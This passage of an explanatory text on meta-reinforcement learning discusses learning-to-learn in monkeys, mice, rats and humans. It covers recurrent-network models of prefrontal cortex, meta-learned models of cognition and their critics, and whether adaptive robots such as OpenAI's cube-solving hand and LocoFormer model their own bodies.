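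The monkey has to guess on the first choice in each block, but the result shows which object is the right one, whichever it picks. Inexperienced monkeys still came to prefer the right object only gradually, and they were just as slow with the next pair. After a few hundred pairs, they chose correctly from the second try onwards. They had never seen the new objects, so their way of learning about objects had improved.

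Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, gave a version of this task to a recurrent network. The network saw a simulated screen and had to turn its view towards one of two photographs. It received a reward of 1 for choosing the correct photograph and a penalty of 1 for choosing the other. Each lifetime consisted of six choices between the same two photographs. After training, the researchers froze the weights and tested the network on photographs it had never seen. It guessed on the first choice and was almost always correct afterwards. Its learning curves at successive stages of training closely resembled those of Harlow's monkeys.

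A network might have done this just by learning to avoid a photograph after losing a point for choosing it. The researchers therefore trained the same kind of network on a variant in which the wrong photograph changed on every choice. It did equally well, so it must have remembered the right photograph even when its first guess was wrong.

### The hypothesis claim by claim

Wang and colleagues simulated six tasks, including Harlow's, to support a theory about the brain. In the standard account of learning from reward, the release of *dopamine*, a chemical messenger, briefly rises when the prediction error of temporal-difference learning is positive and briefly falls when it is negative. This signal strengthens or weakens *synapses*, the connections between neurons, in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps select actions.

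Two sets of findings fitted this account poorly. Neurons in the *prefrontal cortex*, at the front of the brain, track recent choices, recent rewards and the values of the available options, as though this region had a reinforcement learning procedure of its own. Dopamine signals also reflect knowledge of how a task is structured, which simple stored values do not contain. Wang and colleagues proposed an explanation for both:

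1. The prefrontal cortex, together with the parts of the striatum and thalamus it connects with, forms a recurrent network. It receives information about what the animal perceives, what it has just done and what reward followed, and it produces actions and value estimates.
2. Dopamine carries a prediction error that slowly adjusts the synapses of this network, by model-free reinforcement learning.
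3. Animals face a series of related tasks instead of a single one.
4. Under these conditions, the network's activity comes to run a second, faster learning procedure, which suits the tasks the animal has met and works without further changes to its synapses.

Other researchers had already proposed the first three claims, and only the fourth was new. In this proposal, dopamine would serve as the outer loop and prefrontal activity as the inner loop.

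### Which earlier findings it explained

The simulated network reproduced several known results with its weights frozen. In a task based on an experiment with monkeys, its units tracked the last action, the last reward and the value of the choice, as neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex did. Like people and the bandit network described earlier, it learned faster when payouts changed more often. About 37 per cent of its units tracked how changeable the payouts were, and suppressing the two that did so most strongly made the network learn more slowly. In the two-step task described earlier, its prediction errors matched those of a planner.

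The third simulation concerned a puzzle about dopamine. Ethan Bromberg-Martin and colleagues had trained monkeys to look at a target that appeared on the left or the right. One side brought juice and the other nothing, and the sides occasionally swapped without warning. After a monkey discovered that one side had changed, its dopamine neurons responded differently to the other side too, before the monkey had any new experience of that side.

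Suppose the left side has just stopped giving a reward, and the right side now gives a reward of 1. Before the next target appears, the monkey expects 0.5, because either side may come up. If the right target appears, a learner that stores a separate value for each side still has a value of 0 for the right, so its prediction error is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. A learner that infers the swap has a value of 1, so its error is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. Both the dopamine neurons and the simulation behaved like the second learner. The simulation's prediction errors used value estimates from the recurrent network, which had learned in training that the two sides always swap together.

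The match was imperfect. The monkeys' dopamine response was smaller for an inferred change than for one they had experienced, and the network showed no such difference. Earlier models had also explained the effect, by supposing that the prefrontal cortex or the hippocampus represents the hidden state of the task and supplies it to the dopamine system. Wang and colleagues added an account of how dopamine-driven training could produce such a representation.

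Another simulation led to a new interpretation of what happens when experimenters interfere with dopamine. Colin Stopper and colleagues gave rats a choice between a lever that always delivered a small reward and one that sometimes delivered a large one. The rats chose a lever less often when the researchers blocked the dopamine signal that followed its reward, and they chose the risky lever more often when the researchers triggered dopamine after it had delivered nothing. The usual explanation is that the altered dopamine signals changed the rats' synapses.

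Wang and colleagues gave their network the prediction error as an input instead of the reward. The safe lever gave a reward of 1, and the risky one gave 4 with a probability of either 0.125 or 0.5, for an average of 0.5 or 2. To simulate blocking dopamine after a large reward, they subtracted 4 from this input. The network's preferences shifted as the rats' had, even though its weights were fixed. Dopamine could therefore have two roles, training synapses over many tasks and carrying the latest result to the prefrontal network. But the simulation shows only that the second role is enough to produce the behaviour, and a change in synapses could explain the rats' behaviour equally well.

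### Whether a brain could be trained this way

In these simulations, the "dopamine" training used *backpropagation through time*, which calculates how each weight contributed to results many steps later and corrects each weight individually. A dopamine signal is roughly the same across a great many synapses and doesn't specify how any one of them should change. The simulations therefore show what a successful outer loop would produce, but not whether dopamine could provide one.

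The amount of training is a further difficulty. Harlow's published curves end at the 312th pair of objects. Wang and colleagues trained 50 networks, but only 14 reached top performance, and the published curves are averages of those 14. Much of the networks' training went into learning to process images and aim at the screen, which monkeys could already do. But even after rising above chance, the median successful network needed another 4,875 lifetimes to reach its best performance, more than 15 times the number of object pairs in Harlow's curves. That count seems to cover only one of the 32 copies of each network that trained in parallel, so the real total may be far larger.

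*Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* (Sandbrink and Summerfield, 2024) presents meta-learning as a remedy for the implausible amounts of data that deep learning normally requires. However, meta-training still requires much of that data. A defender of the hypothesis can reasonably reply that a monkey also arrives at the laboratory with a lifetime of experience with objects and food. But this means that the number of training tasks in a simulation cannot be compared directly with the number an animal needs, so the resemblance between the learning curves is weaker evidence than it looks.

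### Blocking plasticity in mice

If, as the theory holds, synaptic change builds the fast learning procedure and activity runs it, blocking synaptic change should hinder an animal that is still learning to learn but not one that has finished. Simulations can't test this prediction, but Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) tested it in mice in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*. The orbitofrontal cortex is a part of the prefrontal cortex whose neurons are known to signal value.

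Thirsty mice, with their heads held still, licked one of two ports to get water. On each trial, the apparatus loaded water into one port with probability 0.6 and into the other with probability 0.1 (or 0.525 and 0.175). Water stayed in a port until the mouse collected it. Every 60 to 80 trials, the probabilities changed without a signal. Within a session, a mouse had to work out from its recent rewards which port was currently better. Mice became better at this over many sessions, and the researchers counted this improvement as learning to learn.

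To block synaptic change, the researchers used a protein that inhibits the enzyme CaMKII under blue light. Synapses need CaMKII to grow stronger. The protein stops new strengthening but leaves existing connections intact. In slices of brain tissue, light prevented the growth that normally accompanies strengthening. Five mice had the inhibitor in their orbitofrontal cortex, and five from the same litters had only a fluorescent protein. Both groups received light in that region for three seconds after every choice, for 30 sessions.

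The groups performed equally well for the first five days. In both later periods, days 6 to 20 and days 21 to 30, the mice with the inhibitor chose the better side less often and relied less on their recent rewards. This suggests that at least some of the relevant learning took place in the treated region. Damage from the treatment is an unlikely explanation, because the light did not alter the neurons' firing, and after 30 sessions the neurons still fired normally and signalled value. The mice were also as engaged in the task as before. Hattori and colleagues describe the learning as delayed, so other regions or other kinds of synaptic change may have supported the rest of it.

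They then trained five more mice to expert level without the light and switched it on in every other session. Performance and reliance on past rewards did not detectably change. This is the study's most informative result, because if the mice had been tracking the better side by strengthening orbitofrontal synapses from trial to trial, they should have had trouble in every session with the light on. Five mice are a small sample for a finding of no difference, but each served as its own comparison, and the same treatment had produced a clear effect during training.

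### Silencing the same region

In a third experiment, Hattori and colleagues silenced the orbitofrontal cortex itself in six expert mice, using red light to activate local inhibitory neurons. They did this for several seconds before the choice in about 13 per cent of trials. On those trials the mice largely stopped using their reward history and relied instead on a preference for one side, which was unrelated to recent rewards and drifted slowly over days. The same light had no significant effect in five control mice that lacked the light-sensitive protein.

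The region's activity is therefore necessary for using past rewards, but it would also be necessary if the values were stored in the region's synapses, because silenced neurons can't transmit what their synapses store. So the silencing experiment distinguishes the theories less well than the experiment that blocked plasticity in experts.

After a silenced trial, the mice largely went back to using their reward history on the following trials, which is harder for the theory to explain. A recurrent network that keeps its only record of the past in its activity should lose that record when the activity stops. The silencing may have been incomplete, or another region may have held a copy of the record. Hattori and colleagues do expect other areas to help maintain values. Some of the record may instead have been in synapses, in a fast form that the inhibitor does not affect.

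Sandbrink and Summerfield suggest that the prefrontal cortex might implement meta-reinforcement learning through gates that depend on fast synaptic change, and Hattori and colleagues could not rule out short-term changes in how much transmitter a synapse releases. If fast learning does depend on such changes, slow learning would still shape it, but the claim that it consists only of activity, with fixed connections, would be wrong. In 2018, Wang and colleagues knew of no evidence that brief dopamine signals could change synapses within seconds. This counts against dopamine as the driver of such changes, but not against fast synaptic change in general.

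### Similar signals, different strategies

Hattori and colleagues also trained five recurrent networks on the same task and compared them with seven mice whose neurons they recorded over weeks. In both the mice and the networks, the pattern of activity that represented value changed a lot from session to session at first and later became stable. The more similar this pattern was in two sessions, the more similarly the animal or network used its past rewards in them.

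The mice and the networks nevertheless used different strategies. Because water stays in a port until collected, a port becomes more likely to contain water the longer it goes unvisited. The poorer port, loaded with probability 0.1 per trial, is 61 per cent likely to contain water after nine trials without a visit, slightly better than the 60 per cent chance at the richer port if the mouse has just emptied it. The networks learned to exploit this by alternating between the ports. The mice showed no tendency to alternate and mostly learned to favour the port with the higher probability. The signal for the difference in value between left and right, which directly determines the choice, also grew stronger during training in the networks but not in the mice. One would expect value signals to stabilise in many systems that become good at a task, so the resemblance does not establish that mice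 and networks run the same algorithm.

The researchers also built the division between slow and fast learning into the networks by letting the weights change only after each session of 500 trials. They did this because networks that update after every trial tend to use those updates to learn within the session. Nothing is known to impose such a rule on mice, so the similar division in mice is more impressive than the one in the networks. However, none of the experiments manipulated dopamine, so they support the claims about prefrontal synapses and activity but don't test whether dopamine provides the teaching signal.

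### Recordings from rats as they learn a rule

In the preprint *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) recorded from the medial prefrontal cortex of four rats while their way of learning changed. The rats looked for food in a maze with three patches, each with two ports that gave food with a probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. After one or two weeks, the researchers added a rule under which a port's probability fell each time a rat returned to it without leaving the patch, and recovered when the rat went to another patch. They shuffled the starting probabilities between sessions, so the rats had to find the best patch again each session, but the rule stayed the same. Each rat completed about 9,500 trials.

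On the first day with the rule, the rats tended to stay in a patch until the food ran out. By days 5 to 7, they had learned to leave the best patch for a brief visit to a poorer one and then return, often even when the poorer patch had just rewarded them. Sun and colleagues fitted a learning model to the rats' choices, with a factor that would equal 1 if a rat ignored depletion. The fitted factor began close to 1 and fell to near the true value of 0.8.

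They then trained decoders to read the "switch value", the appeal of leaving the current patch for another, from the activity of 70 to 500 neurons. Two changes accompanied the new behaviour:

| Moment | First day | Days 5 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a patch, before any outcome | switch value is a little lower than when the rat last left | switch value is much lower, in three of the four rats |
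| After a reward on entering a patch | switch value falls | switch value rises |

The first change suggests that the rats now expected the patch to have recovered. The second suggests that they expected it to run out soon, despite the reward. If the prefrontal cortex had kept averaging recent rewards while another region learned the rule, the decoded value should have kept falling after a reward even when the rats' behaviour stopped following that average.

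The decoders were trained on values from the behavioural model, so they may have merely reproduced its assumptions. Sun and colleagues guarded against this by not training the decoders on any trial in which a rat changed patches. This protects the first comparison better than the second, which also uses trials in which the rat stayed. A separate analysis grouped trials by how soon the rat would leave instead of by the model's values, and it found a similar reset when rats entered a patch late in learning.

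Sun and colleagues did not interfere with the neurons or measure any synapses, so the recordings could look the same if another region had learned the rule and sent the result to the prefrontal cortex. They also excluded a fifth rat, partly because the behavioural model fitted its behaviour poorly. The study makes the hypothesis more specific by describing what changes in prefrontal activity during learning to learn, but the evidence that the region's own synapses cause the change still comes mainly from the mice.

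### Learning when to stop and think

The network of Wang and colleagues responds immediately at every step, whereas people often pause before they act. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) gave a meta-trained agent the option of thinking. The agent moved through a maze on a four-by-four grid, looking for a hidden goal. Each time it reached the goal, it received a reward and was moved to a random position, from which it had to return to the goal. A lifetime lasted 20 simulated seconds, after which the walls and the goal changed.

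At each step the agent could move, which took 400 milliseconds, or perform a *rollout*, which took 120. In a rollout, it imagined up to eight moves, drawing each from its own policy and using a learned world model to predict where it would lead. The recurrent network then received the imagined path and a signal for whether it reached the goal. This input changed the network's hidden state, which influenced the next move. A rollout takes 0.3 times as long as a move, so it is worthwhile only if it saves more than 0.3 moves on average.

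Jensen and colleagues gave their agents the ability to perform rollouts but no knowledge of when to use them. The trained agents chose to perform one on about 30 per cent of steps. A successful rollout made the agent more likely to take the first imagined move, and an unsuccessful one made it less likely. When the researchers prevented rollouts, or kept their number the same but shuffled their timing, the agents earned less reward. Withholding the imagined path from the network removed most of the benefit, so rollouts did not help only by giving the network extra processing time.

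### Human pauses and hippocampal replay

Ninety-four people played the same game online. The researchers estimated how long each person thought before a move by accounting for the time they took to move when the screen showed the best path. People thought longer when the goal was further away and before the first move from a new position, and the agents ran more rollouts in the same situations.

To compare the agent with people move by move, Jensen and colleagues took it through each person's actual path and recorded how likely it was to choose a rollout at every point. This likelihood had a correlation of 0.19 with human thinking time. Distance to the goal alone had a higher correlation, 0.27, and controlling for distance reduced the agent's correlation to 0.07. That is more than chance would produce, but it accounts for about half of one per cent of the variation. The agent's behaviour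 suggests that thinking time depends on distance because planning is more useful on longer routes, but it predicts little about individual pauses beyond the effect of distance.

The agents also had far more practice than the people. They trained on eight million mazes, equivalent to about five years of continuous play, while the people understood the game from written instructions and played for about 13 minutes.

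The proposed brain counterpart of a rollout is *replay* in the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation. Neurons there fire when an animal is in particular places, and when it rests they sometimes fire in sequences that trace a path through those places. Jensen and colleagues reanalysed recordings that John Widloski and David Foster made from rats in a maze with changing walls. The rats alternated between a "home" location, which they could learn, and "away" locations that varied unpredictably.

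Replays tended to avoid the current walls and pass through the goal more often than expected by chance. If a replay before a trip home reached the goal without crossing a wall, the rat was more likely to set off in the replay's direction. This effect was not significant before trips to an unknown location, when the rat could not have known which replays were successful.

Replays resemble rollouts partly because Jensen and colleagues designed rollouts to trace paths through space and occur only while the agent was stationary. The link between replay and the next move is also ambiguous, because a rat that already knows the way home would replay the right path and take it even if the replay had no influence. The researchers therefore looked at successive replays while the rat stayed in place. Later replays were more likely to reach the goal, as the model predicts if each replay improves the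 policy that generates the next. But rats might be more likely to stop replaying after a successful replay than after an unsuccessful one, which would also affect the sequence, and the recordings cannot fully separate the two explanations.

Replay also seems to have more than one function. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that people replayed possible future paths more before a choice when planning was more useful, which fits the model. After learning the result of a choice, however, people replayed paths they had visited less in the recent past, which looks more like preserving memories than planning.

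## Meta-learned networks as models of human thinking

The prefrontal hypothesis is a claim about how the brain works. Psychologists can also use meta-trained networks more modestly, to model what people do. *Meta-learned models of cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) sets out a research programme for this. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the paper with commentaries and a reply.

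The programme builds on *rational analysis*. A researcher states what people are trying to achieve and what their surroundings are like, works out the best way to learn under those assumptions, and compares it with human behaviour. If the two disagree, the researcher revises the assumptions. Researchers usually derive the best way to learn from Bayes' rule, but a network that reaches the optimum of meta-training should behave like a Bayesian learner, so they can use the network instead.

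In the article's main example, a biologist has measured three insects of a new species, at 16, 12 and 15 centimetres, and wants to predict the length of the next. Suppose that the average lengths of species follow a bell curve centred on 10 centimetres with a standard deviation of 3, and that individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2. The Bayesian prediction weights the prior expectation and the measurements by their reliability:

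$$\frac{10/3^2 + (16 + 12 + 15)/2^2}{1/3^2 + 3/2^2} \approx 13.8$$

This is slightly below the average of the three measurements, 14.3, because species that long are uncommon. Binz and colleagues trained a recurrent network on simulated species, and its predictions closely resembled the exact ones.

### Why not use Bayes' rule directly

When a meta-learned network and a Bayesian calculation give the same prediction, the network seems to add only computing time. One argument for the network is that it can approximate the Bayesian answer even when the exact calculation is intractable. Other approximation methods can also do this, and Binz and colleagues accept that only experiments can show which method describes people best.

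Their more distinctive argument is that a meta-learned network can be used even when nobody can write the problem down. A Bayesian model needs an explicit statement of what the learner expects. When Lucas and colleagues (2015) modelled how people learn the relation between two quantities, they assumed that people expect 98.8 per cent of relations to be linear, 1.1 per cent to be quadratic and 0.1 per cent to have some other shape. The model worked well, but nobody knows how often such relations occur in real life. A network needs only examples, so it could learn from a large database of insect measurements even if no one could say exactly how climate, genes and age determine an insect's length.

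The other two arguments are that researchers can limit a network's complexity to reflect the limits of human minds, and that they can build findings about the brain into its design, as Ritter and colleagues did with episodic memory.

### How a limited budget produces shortcuts

Suppose a person has to judge which of two towns is larger from three clues, such as which one has a university. Each clue favours one town, and the clues are right 80, 70 and 60 per cent of the time, independently of each other.

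| Rule | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Follow the best clue | 80% |
| Follow the majority of clues | 78.8% |
| Follow a clue picked at random | 70% |

Following the best clue works as well as weighing all three by their exact reliability, because the other two together are slightly weaker evidence than the best one alone. A person who knows only which town each clue favours can do almost as well by choosing the town that more clues favour.

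The second person could also learn from feedback how reliable each clue is. Over ten choices, though, even perfect knowledge would raise the expected number of correct answers only from 7.88 to 8. Whether that is worth the trouble depends on the price of complexity. In simplified form, the outer loop could maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[\text{correct choices}] - \beta\, B(\theta)$$

where B is the *description length*, the number of bits needed to store the network's weights, and β is the price of one bit. If learning the reliabilities took 30 more bits than counting, it would be worthwhile only at a price below 0.12/30, or 0.004 correct choices per bit. At any higher price, counting is the better solution.

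Binz, Gershman, Schulz and Endres (2022) limited the description length of networks trained on choices between pairs of options. They report that the networks found two shortcuts. The networks relied on a single feature when given the features' ranking, and weighted all features equally when given only whether each counted for or against an option. When given neither, they combined the features with different weights.

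Another way to limit a network is to give it fewer hidden units, which reduces the memory it needs while running. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020) trained a network with a single hidden unit on probability problems, and it showed two well-known human biases, *base-rate neglect* and *conservatism*. Base-rate neglect means ignoring how common something is in the first place. Suppose an illness affects 1 person in 100, and a test detects every case but also gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of healthy people. The chance that someone with a positive result is ill is about 9 per cent, but a person who ignores how rare the illness is would put it at about 91 per cent. Conservatism means changing one's beliefs too little in response to evidence.

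These biases seem to contradict each other, since new evidence has too much influence in one and too little in the other. A limited network can show both because it cannot take full account of everything, and the problems it was trained on determine what it can neglect with the least harm.

### Comparisons with human choices

The network in the study of shortcuts also predicted when people would use each shortcut. As predicted, participants in follow-up experiments relied on one feature when they had information about the ranking, and weighted the features equally when they had information about the directions. This is stronger evidence than finding a shortcut that fits the choices afterwards. Binz and colleagues add that no one has found a Bayesian model that captures all the findings of this study and the one on probability problems, though they think one is possible in theory.

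Binz and Schulz (2022) compared networks with people on exploration. People sometimes choose an option because they know little about it, which is called *directed* exploration and resembles the bonus in UCB1. They also explore by varying their choices at random. The researchers trained a family of meta-reinforcement learning agents with limited complexity. The agents discovered both kinds of exploration and, as Binz and colleagues report, captured human exploration better than alternative approaches did. This comparison does not measure how much of people's behaviour remained unexplained. A family of models is also more flexible than a single model, because researchers can choose the complexity limit that best matches the people they study.

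Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) give another example in *Meta-learning*, their reply to the commentaries. People generally learn more when outcomes are better than expected than when they are worse. Schubert and colleagues (2024) found the same asymmetry in meta-trained models, although nobody had built it in.

### Where people and networks come apart

Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020) found a clear difference between people and meta-reinforcement learning agents. They generated one family of tasks from a grammar (a small set of abstract rules) and made a second family with matching statistics but without the rules.

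A row of eight lights can illustrate such matching. A player uncovers the lights from left to right and guesses whether each will be on. In the structured version, the second half of the row mirrors the first. In the matched version, the fifth light still equals the fourth, but the others are random. Each light is on half the time in both versions, and each pair of neighbours agrees as often in one version as in the other. A player who uses only these statistics will guess an average of 4.5 lights correctly in either version. A player who notices the mirroring will average 6 in the structured version but still 4.5 in the matched one.

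The structured tasks were easier for people, whereas the unstructured ones were easier for the agents to learn. The difference remained even when agents had trained only on structured tasks, so a lack of practice cannot explain it. People seem to look for simple abstract rules, a tendency that ordinary meta-training did not give the agents.

In later work, Kumar and colleagues also trained agents to reproduce task descriptions that people had written in ordinary language. According to Binz and colleagues, this improved the agents' performance and made their preferences more like people's. This result shows that a network can learn useful abstractions from language, but not that people acquire their liking for rules that way, since the people who wrote the descriptions had already found the rules.

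### Which experience the network should have

If a network's behaviour depends on its training tasks, someone has to choose the right ones. In a commentary on the article, Calderan and Visalli argue that this choice is a prior in another form and is no easier to justify than a Bayesian modeller's assumptions. They point out that some Bayesian methods can also learn their priors from data or work without an explicit formula for the likelihood of the data. They also doubt that meta-learning can handle an unpredictable world, because a network needs retraining when its surroundings stop resembling its training tasks.

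Binz and colleagues agree that their models have priors, but reply that it is easier to collect examples from a prior than to write it down. Researchers can use a series of human judgements to draw tasks from people's own expectations, as Kumar and colleagues did. They can also look for tasks that resemble real life. For example, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) asked a language model to generate realistic classification problems and trained a network on them. The network reproduced many known effects in how people learn categories. Binz and colleagues also argue that Bayesian methods can learn their priors only within a class of functions fixed in advance.

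Both ways of collecting tasks have drawbacks. Tasks drawn from people's expectations can make a network behave like people, but they don't explain where those expectations came from. Problems generated by a language model reflect what people have written, which may differ from what they encounter in daily life. The reply also does little to address the point about retraining, and the original article concedes that changing the assumptions means training the network again.

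*Probabilistic Programming versus Meta Learning as Models of Cognition* (2024), a commentary by Ong and colleagues, objects that the usual approach forces researchers to treat human thought as sequence prediction. It recommends *probabilistic programs*, which describe in code how a situation could have produced the observed data and can include neural networks. Ong and colleagues also value Bayesian modelling because it requires researchers to state exactly what problem people are solving. Binz and colleagues answer that researchers can state the problem just as exactly by defining a distribution of tasks, and could even train a network on tasks generated by probabilistic programs.

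### Same choices, different procedures

A network can predict what people do without reaching its choices in the same way. In the example of the two towns, a network that weighed all three clues would always choose the same town as a person who looked only at the best clue. A researcher could not distinguish the two procedures from any number of choices with these clues. The researcher would have to record which clues people looked at, or change the reliability of the clues so that the procedures led to different choices.

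Vriens, Horan and colleagues think the programme is poorly suited to finding such procedures. In their commentary on the article, they call the programme's networks black boxes with "immense numbers of free parameters" that are hard to interpret or refute. They prefer models in which people design the learning system and meta-learning adjusts only its settings. In their own model, a component that represents part of the prefrontal cortex monitors rewards. When rewards fall, it raises dopamine and noradrenaline, which improves the performance of other components but carries a penalty.

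Binz and colleagues respond that the weights are not free parameters in the usual sense, because training adjusts them to perform a task, not to match human data. This is a good answer to the charge that a large network could fit anything, but it applies only to the weights, not to the researcher's choice of training tasks, network design and complexity limit. If researchers adjust those until the network resembles people, they are fitting the model to people indirectly. Predictions for new experiments, like those about the two shortcuts, are the best protection against this.

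According to the reply, researchers can also refute any particular network by comparing it with rivals, although the framework as a whole is harder to refute. The critics have a stronger case on interpretation. Binz and colleagues themselves say that perhaps the greatest drawback of meta-learning is that it gives researchers no formula to inspect. There are partial remedies. For example, the networks in the study of shortcuts produced explicit feature weights for each choice, so the researchers could see which strategy the networks were using.

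It is also unclear how much a network's design matters. Binz and colleagues cite a large comparison by Conwell and colleagues (2022) as evidence that training data matter more than design. In that comparison, different designs predicted activity in the human visual system almost equally well, while the training data made a much bigger difference. But if very different designs predict brain activity equally well, good predictions cannot show which design the brain resembles.

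*Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights* (2025) examined the role of design more directly by meta-training 430 models that varied in type, depth and width, and comparing them with the same designs trained in the usual way from random weights. Under the usual training, both the design and how the data were represented substantially affected performance. A researcher who compares people with only one network therefore cannot tell whether a mismatch comes from the design, the starting weights or the training tasks.

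### Evolution and childhood

Even if a network and a person used the same procedure, they could have acquired it in different ways. Binz and colleagues make no claim about how people acquire their ways of learning. They use only the fully trained network and treat training as a way to build it.

In *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, Wang (2020) describes three nested levels of learning in nature. Evolution supplies abilities that are useful almost everywhere, experience over a lifetime teaches the general structure of certain kinds of task, and the fastest learning happens within a single task. Hippocampal place cells show how the levels combine. Animals are born with a tendency to form these cells but have to learn which cells stand for which places. Natural selection can also favour fast learning itself, because animals that adapt quickly are more likely to survive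 and pass on the genes that help them do so.

The outer loop of a meta-trained network combines the first two levels in one training run. Its training tasks must therefore represent both the history of a species and the experience of an individual, and the proportion of each is unknown.

In their commentary, Veit and Browning suggest that evolution would favour learning to learn in animals whose environments change, while animals that always face the same problems may do better with fixed ways of learning, which save time and energy. Simulations by Lange and Sprekeler (2020) fit this idea. Their meta-trained agents developed either learning or fixed behaviour, depending on how varied and complex the tasks were and how long the agents had in each. Agents with short lifetimes did best by taking small rewards that were easy to find. The simulations show what would be advantageous, but not how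 any species evolved.

Binz and colleagues would rather measure the expectations people already have than simulate evolution. Childhood offers a more practical way to study how learning develops. Nussenbaum and Hartley point out in their commentary that children's learning may change because they face new problems or because their mental capacity grows. Buschoff, Schulz and Binz (2023) trained networks to learn about physical events, varying the amount of training and the computational resources to see whether either change reproduced the way children's understanding develops.

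## Whether adaptive agents form models of themselves

Most of the agents described so far never have to adjust to a changing body. A bandit player has no body, and the simulated cheetah has the same one in every task. Whether such agents represent anything about themselves depends partly on what "self-model" means.

Take a four-legged robot that limps because its left front knee has jammed. The limp alone is not evidence of a self-model, since a jammed leg drags whatever the robot's network does. The robot might still have any of four things that people call by that name:

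| Possible self-model | What it would hold after the damage | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Model of its body | The left front knee does not bend | Alter this representation and see whether the gait changes to suit a different injury |
| Estimate of its competence | It will probably fall on a steep slope | Offer a short, steep route and a long, flat one |
| Prediction of its own actions | It will take short steps on the slope | Offer a choice that pays off only if it takes short steps later |
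| Representation of itself as itself | The damaged robot is this one | Show it live video of several identical robots, one of them limping, and let it send one for repair |

A robot can have any of these without the others. After a few falls, it could learn to avoid slopes without learning which knee had jammed. It could predict short steps simply because its recent steps were short. It could work out that the third robot in a video has a bad knee, and how that robot will fall, without recognizing the robot as itself.

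Many agents already have something close to an estimate of their own competence. Their value estimate predicts the return under their own policy, so the value at the foot of a slope should drop once the network has detected the damage. But a low value can also mean that the slope is hard for any robot. To isolate competence, a researcher would have to vary the damage on the same slope. The robot must also use the estimate to choose actions, and many policy gradient agents use it only in training.

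### What stays constant and what varies

Meta-training encourages a robot to estimate the properties of its body only if those properties vary between tasks. Suppose a robot has to move exactly one metre with a single command u. Its motor has strength g, so it travels gu metres, and its loss is the squared error, (gu − 1)².

If g is 1 in every task, the outer loop can build the command u = 1 into the weights. The robot then loses nothing, and its memory doesn't have to hold any information about the motor. Now suppose a fault halves the motor's strength in half of the tasks. A policy without memory has to send the same command either way, and the best one is

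$$u = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g]}{\mathbb{E}[g^2]} = \frac{0.75}{0.625} = 1.2$$

with an average loss of 0.1 per move. A policy with memory can also start with 1.2, but it then sees whether it has travelled 1.2 metres or 0.6. From the second move on, it sends 1 or 2 as required and loses nothing. Over ten moves its expected loss is 0.1 instead of 1. To achieve this, its memory must differ between a healthy motor and a faulty one, just as the memory of an agent with two levers must record which lever is good.

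A robot that trained only with a healthy motor and then developed the fault would keep sending 1, so it would travel half a metre and lose 0.25 every time. Its weights suit its original body, but nothing in the robot represents the motor's strength or changes when the motor does.

The robot does not always need to estimate the properties of its body, even when they vary. If it can correct its position before it is scored, it can send the remaining distance as its next command. With the faulty motor, this rule brings it within about 6 centimetres of the target after four commands, without the robot having to estimate the motor's strength.

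The effects of the body and the world are also mixed together. A robot that sends a command of 1.2 and travels 0.6 metres may have a weak motor or be on a slippery floor. If both call for the same command, training gives the robot no reason to tell them apart, and its belief state can describe their combined effect. The world-model theorem does not separate them either, because it recovers the probabilities of what happens after an action, whatever the cause. The difference matters when the robot moves to another floor, because a weak motor would still affect its movement but the old floor would not.

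### A robot hand with broken joints

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI's robotics team trained recurrent networks in simulation and used them to control a real robot hand. Their approach came directly from RL². Each network learned only one job, such as solving the cube or turning a plain block, but the physical conditions varied between simulations, so learning within a lifetime meant finding out about the current conditions.

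The team trained small probes to predict from the hidden state whether each of four properties was above or below average: the size of the cube, its mass, the strength of gravity and the length of a time step. At the start of a run, the probes did little better than chance. After a few seconds of handling, they classified the size of the Rubik's cube correctly more than 80 per cent of the time, but its mass only 50 to 60 per cent of the time. The hidden state of the network that turned the block held more information about mass. The team suggests that mass matters more for the block because that network tosses it, whereas the Rubik's cube network turns the cube more deliberately.

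Networks with more varied training also had more informative memories. Among four networks for the block, the probe's accuracy for size rose from 68 to 83 per cent as the training conditions became more varied. This is what we would expect from the argument about varying features, but the networks with more varied training had also trained for longer, at least in the three cases where the paper gives the time.

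All four properties describe the hand's surroundings, however, so the probes are evidence of a belief about the task, not of a body model. A test with disabled joints comes closer to testing for a body model. The team ran 10,000 simulations in which the hand had to flip the cube 50 times. With an intact hand, the first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around four seconds. When the team disabled a random joint partway through, the failure rate jumped and then gradually fell. When a joint was disabled from the start, the hand became faster and more reliable over the 50 flips but never matched an intact hand on either measure.

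A hand that lost a joint partway through never performed quite as well as one that had lacked a joint from the start. The team suggests that the network's memory may have become fixed on an intact hand, or that the network may have had fewer flips in which to learn about the damage. Clearing the hidden state of a network controlling an undamaged hand also slowed the next flip, which confirms that the networks relied on their memory to adapt.

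The real hand could still turn and flip the cube when it wore a rubber glove or had several fingers strapped together, though the team did not measure how well. Any of these results could come from either a model of the damage or a general shift to a safer grip. A direct test would check whether the hidden state encodes which joint is broken, then copy that state into the controller of an intact hand. If the intact hand began to avoid using a healthy joint, the network would have a body model that it used.

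### Legged robots that work out their own bodies

In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) varied the agent's body. They trained a transformer on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels, and with widely varying masses, joint limits and motor responses. As in RL², they trained the network to maximize total reward across several attempts. The network received no description of its body, but it could use up to 18 seconds of experience.

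The researchers then tested it in simulation on ten existing robot designs that it had not trained on. The score is the average progress towards a goal, from 0 to 1:

| Controller | Source of information about the body | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, immediately | its own experience | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | its own experience | 0.98 |
| Recurrent network with the same training | its own experience | 0.37 |
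| Transformer with a short memory | a description of the body's geometry | 0.78 |
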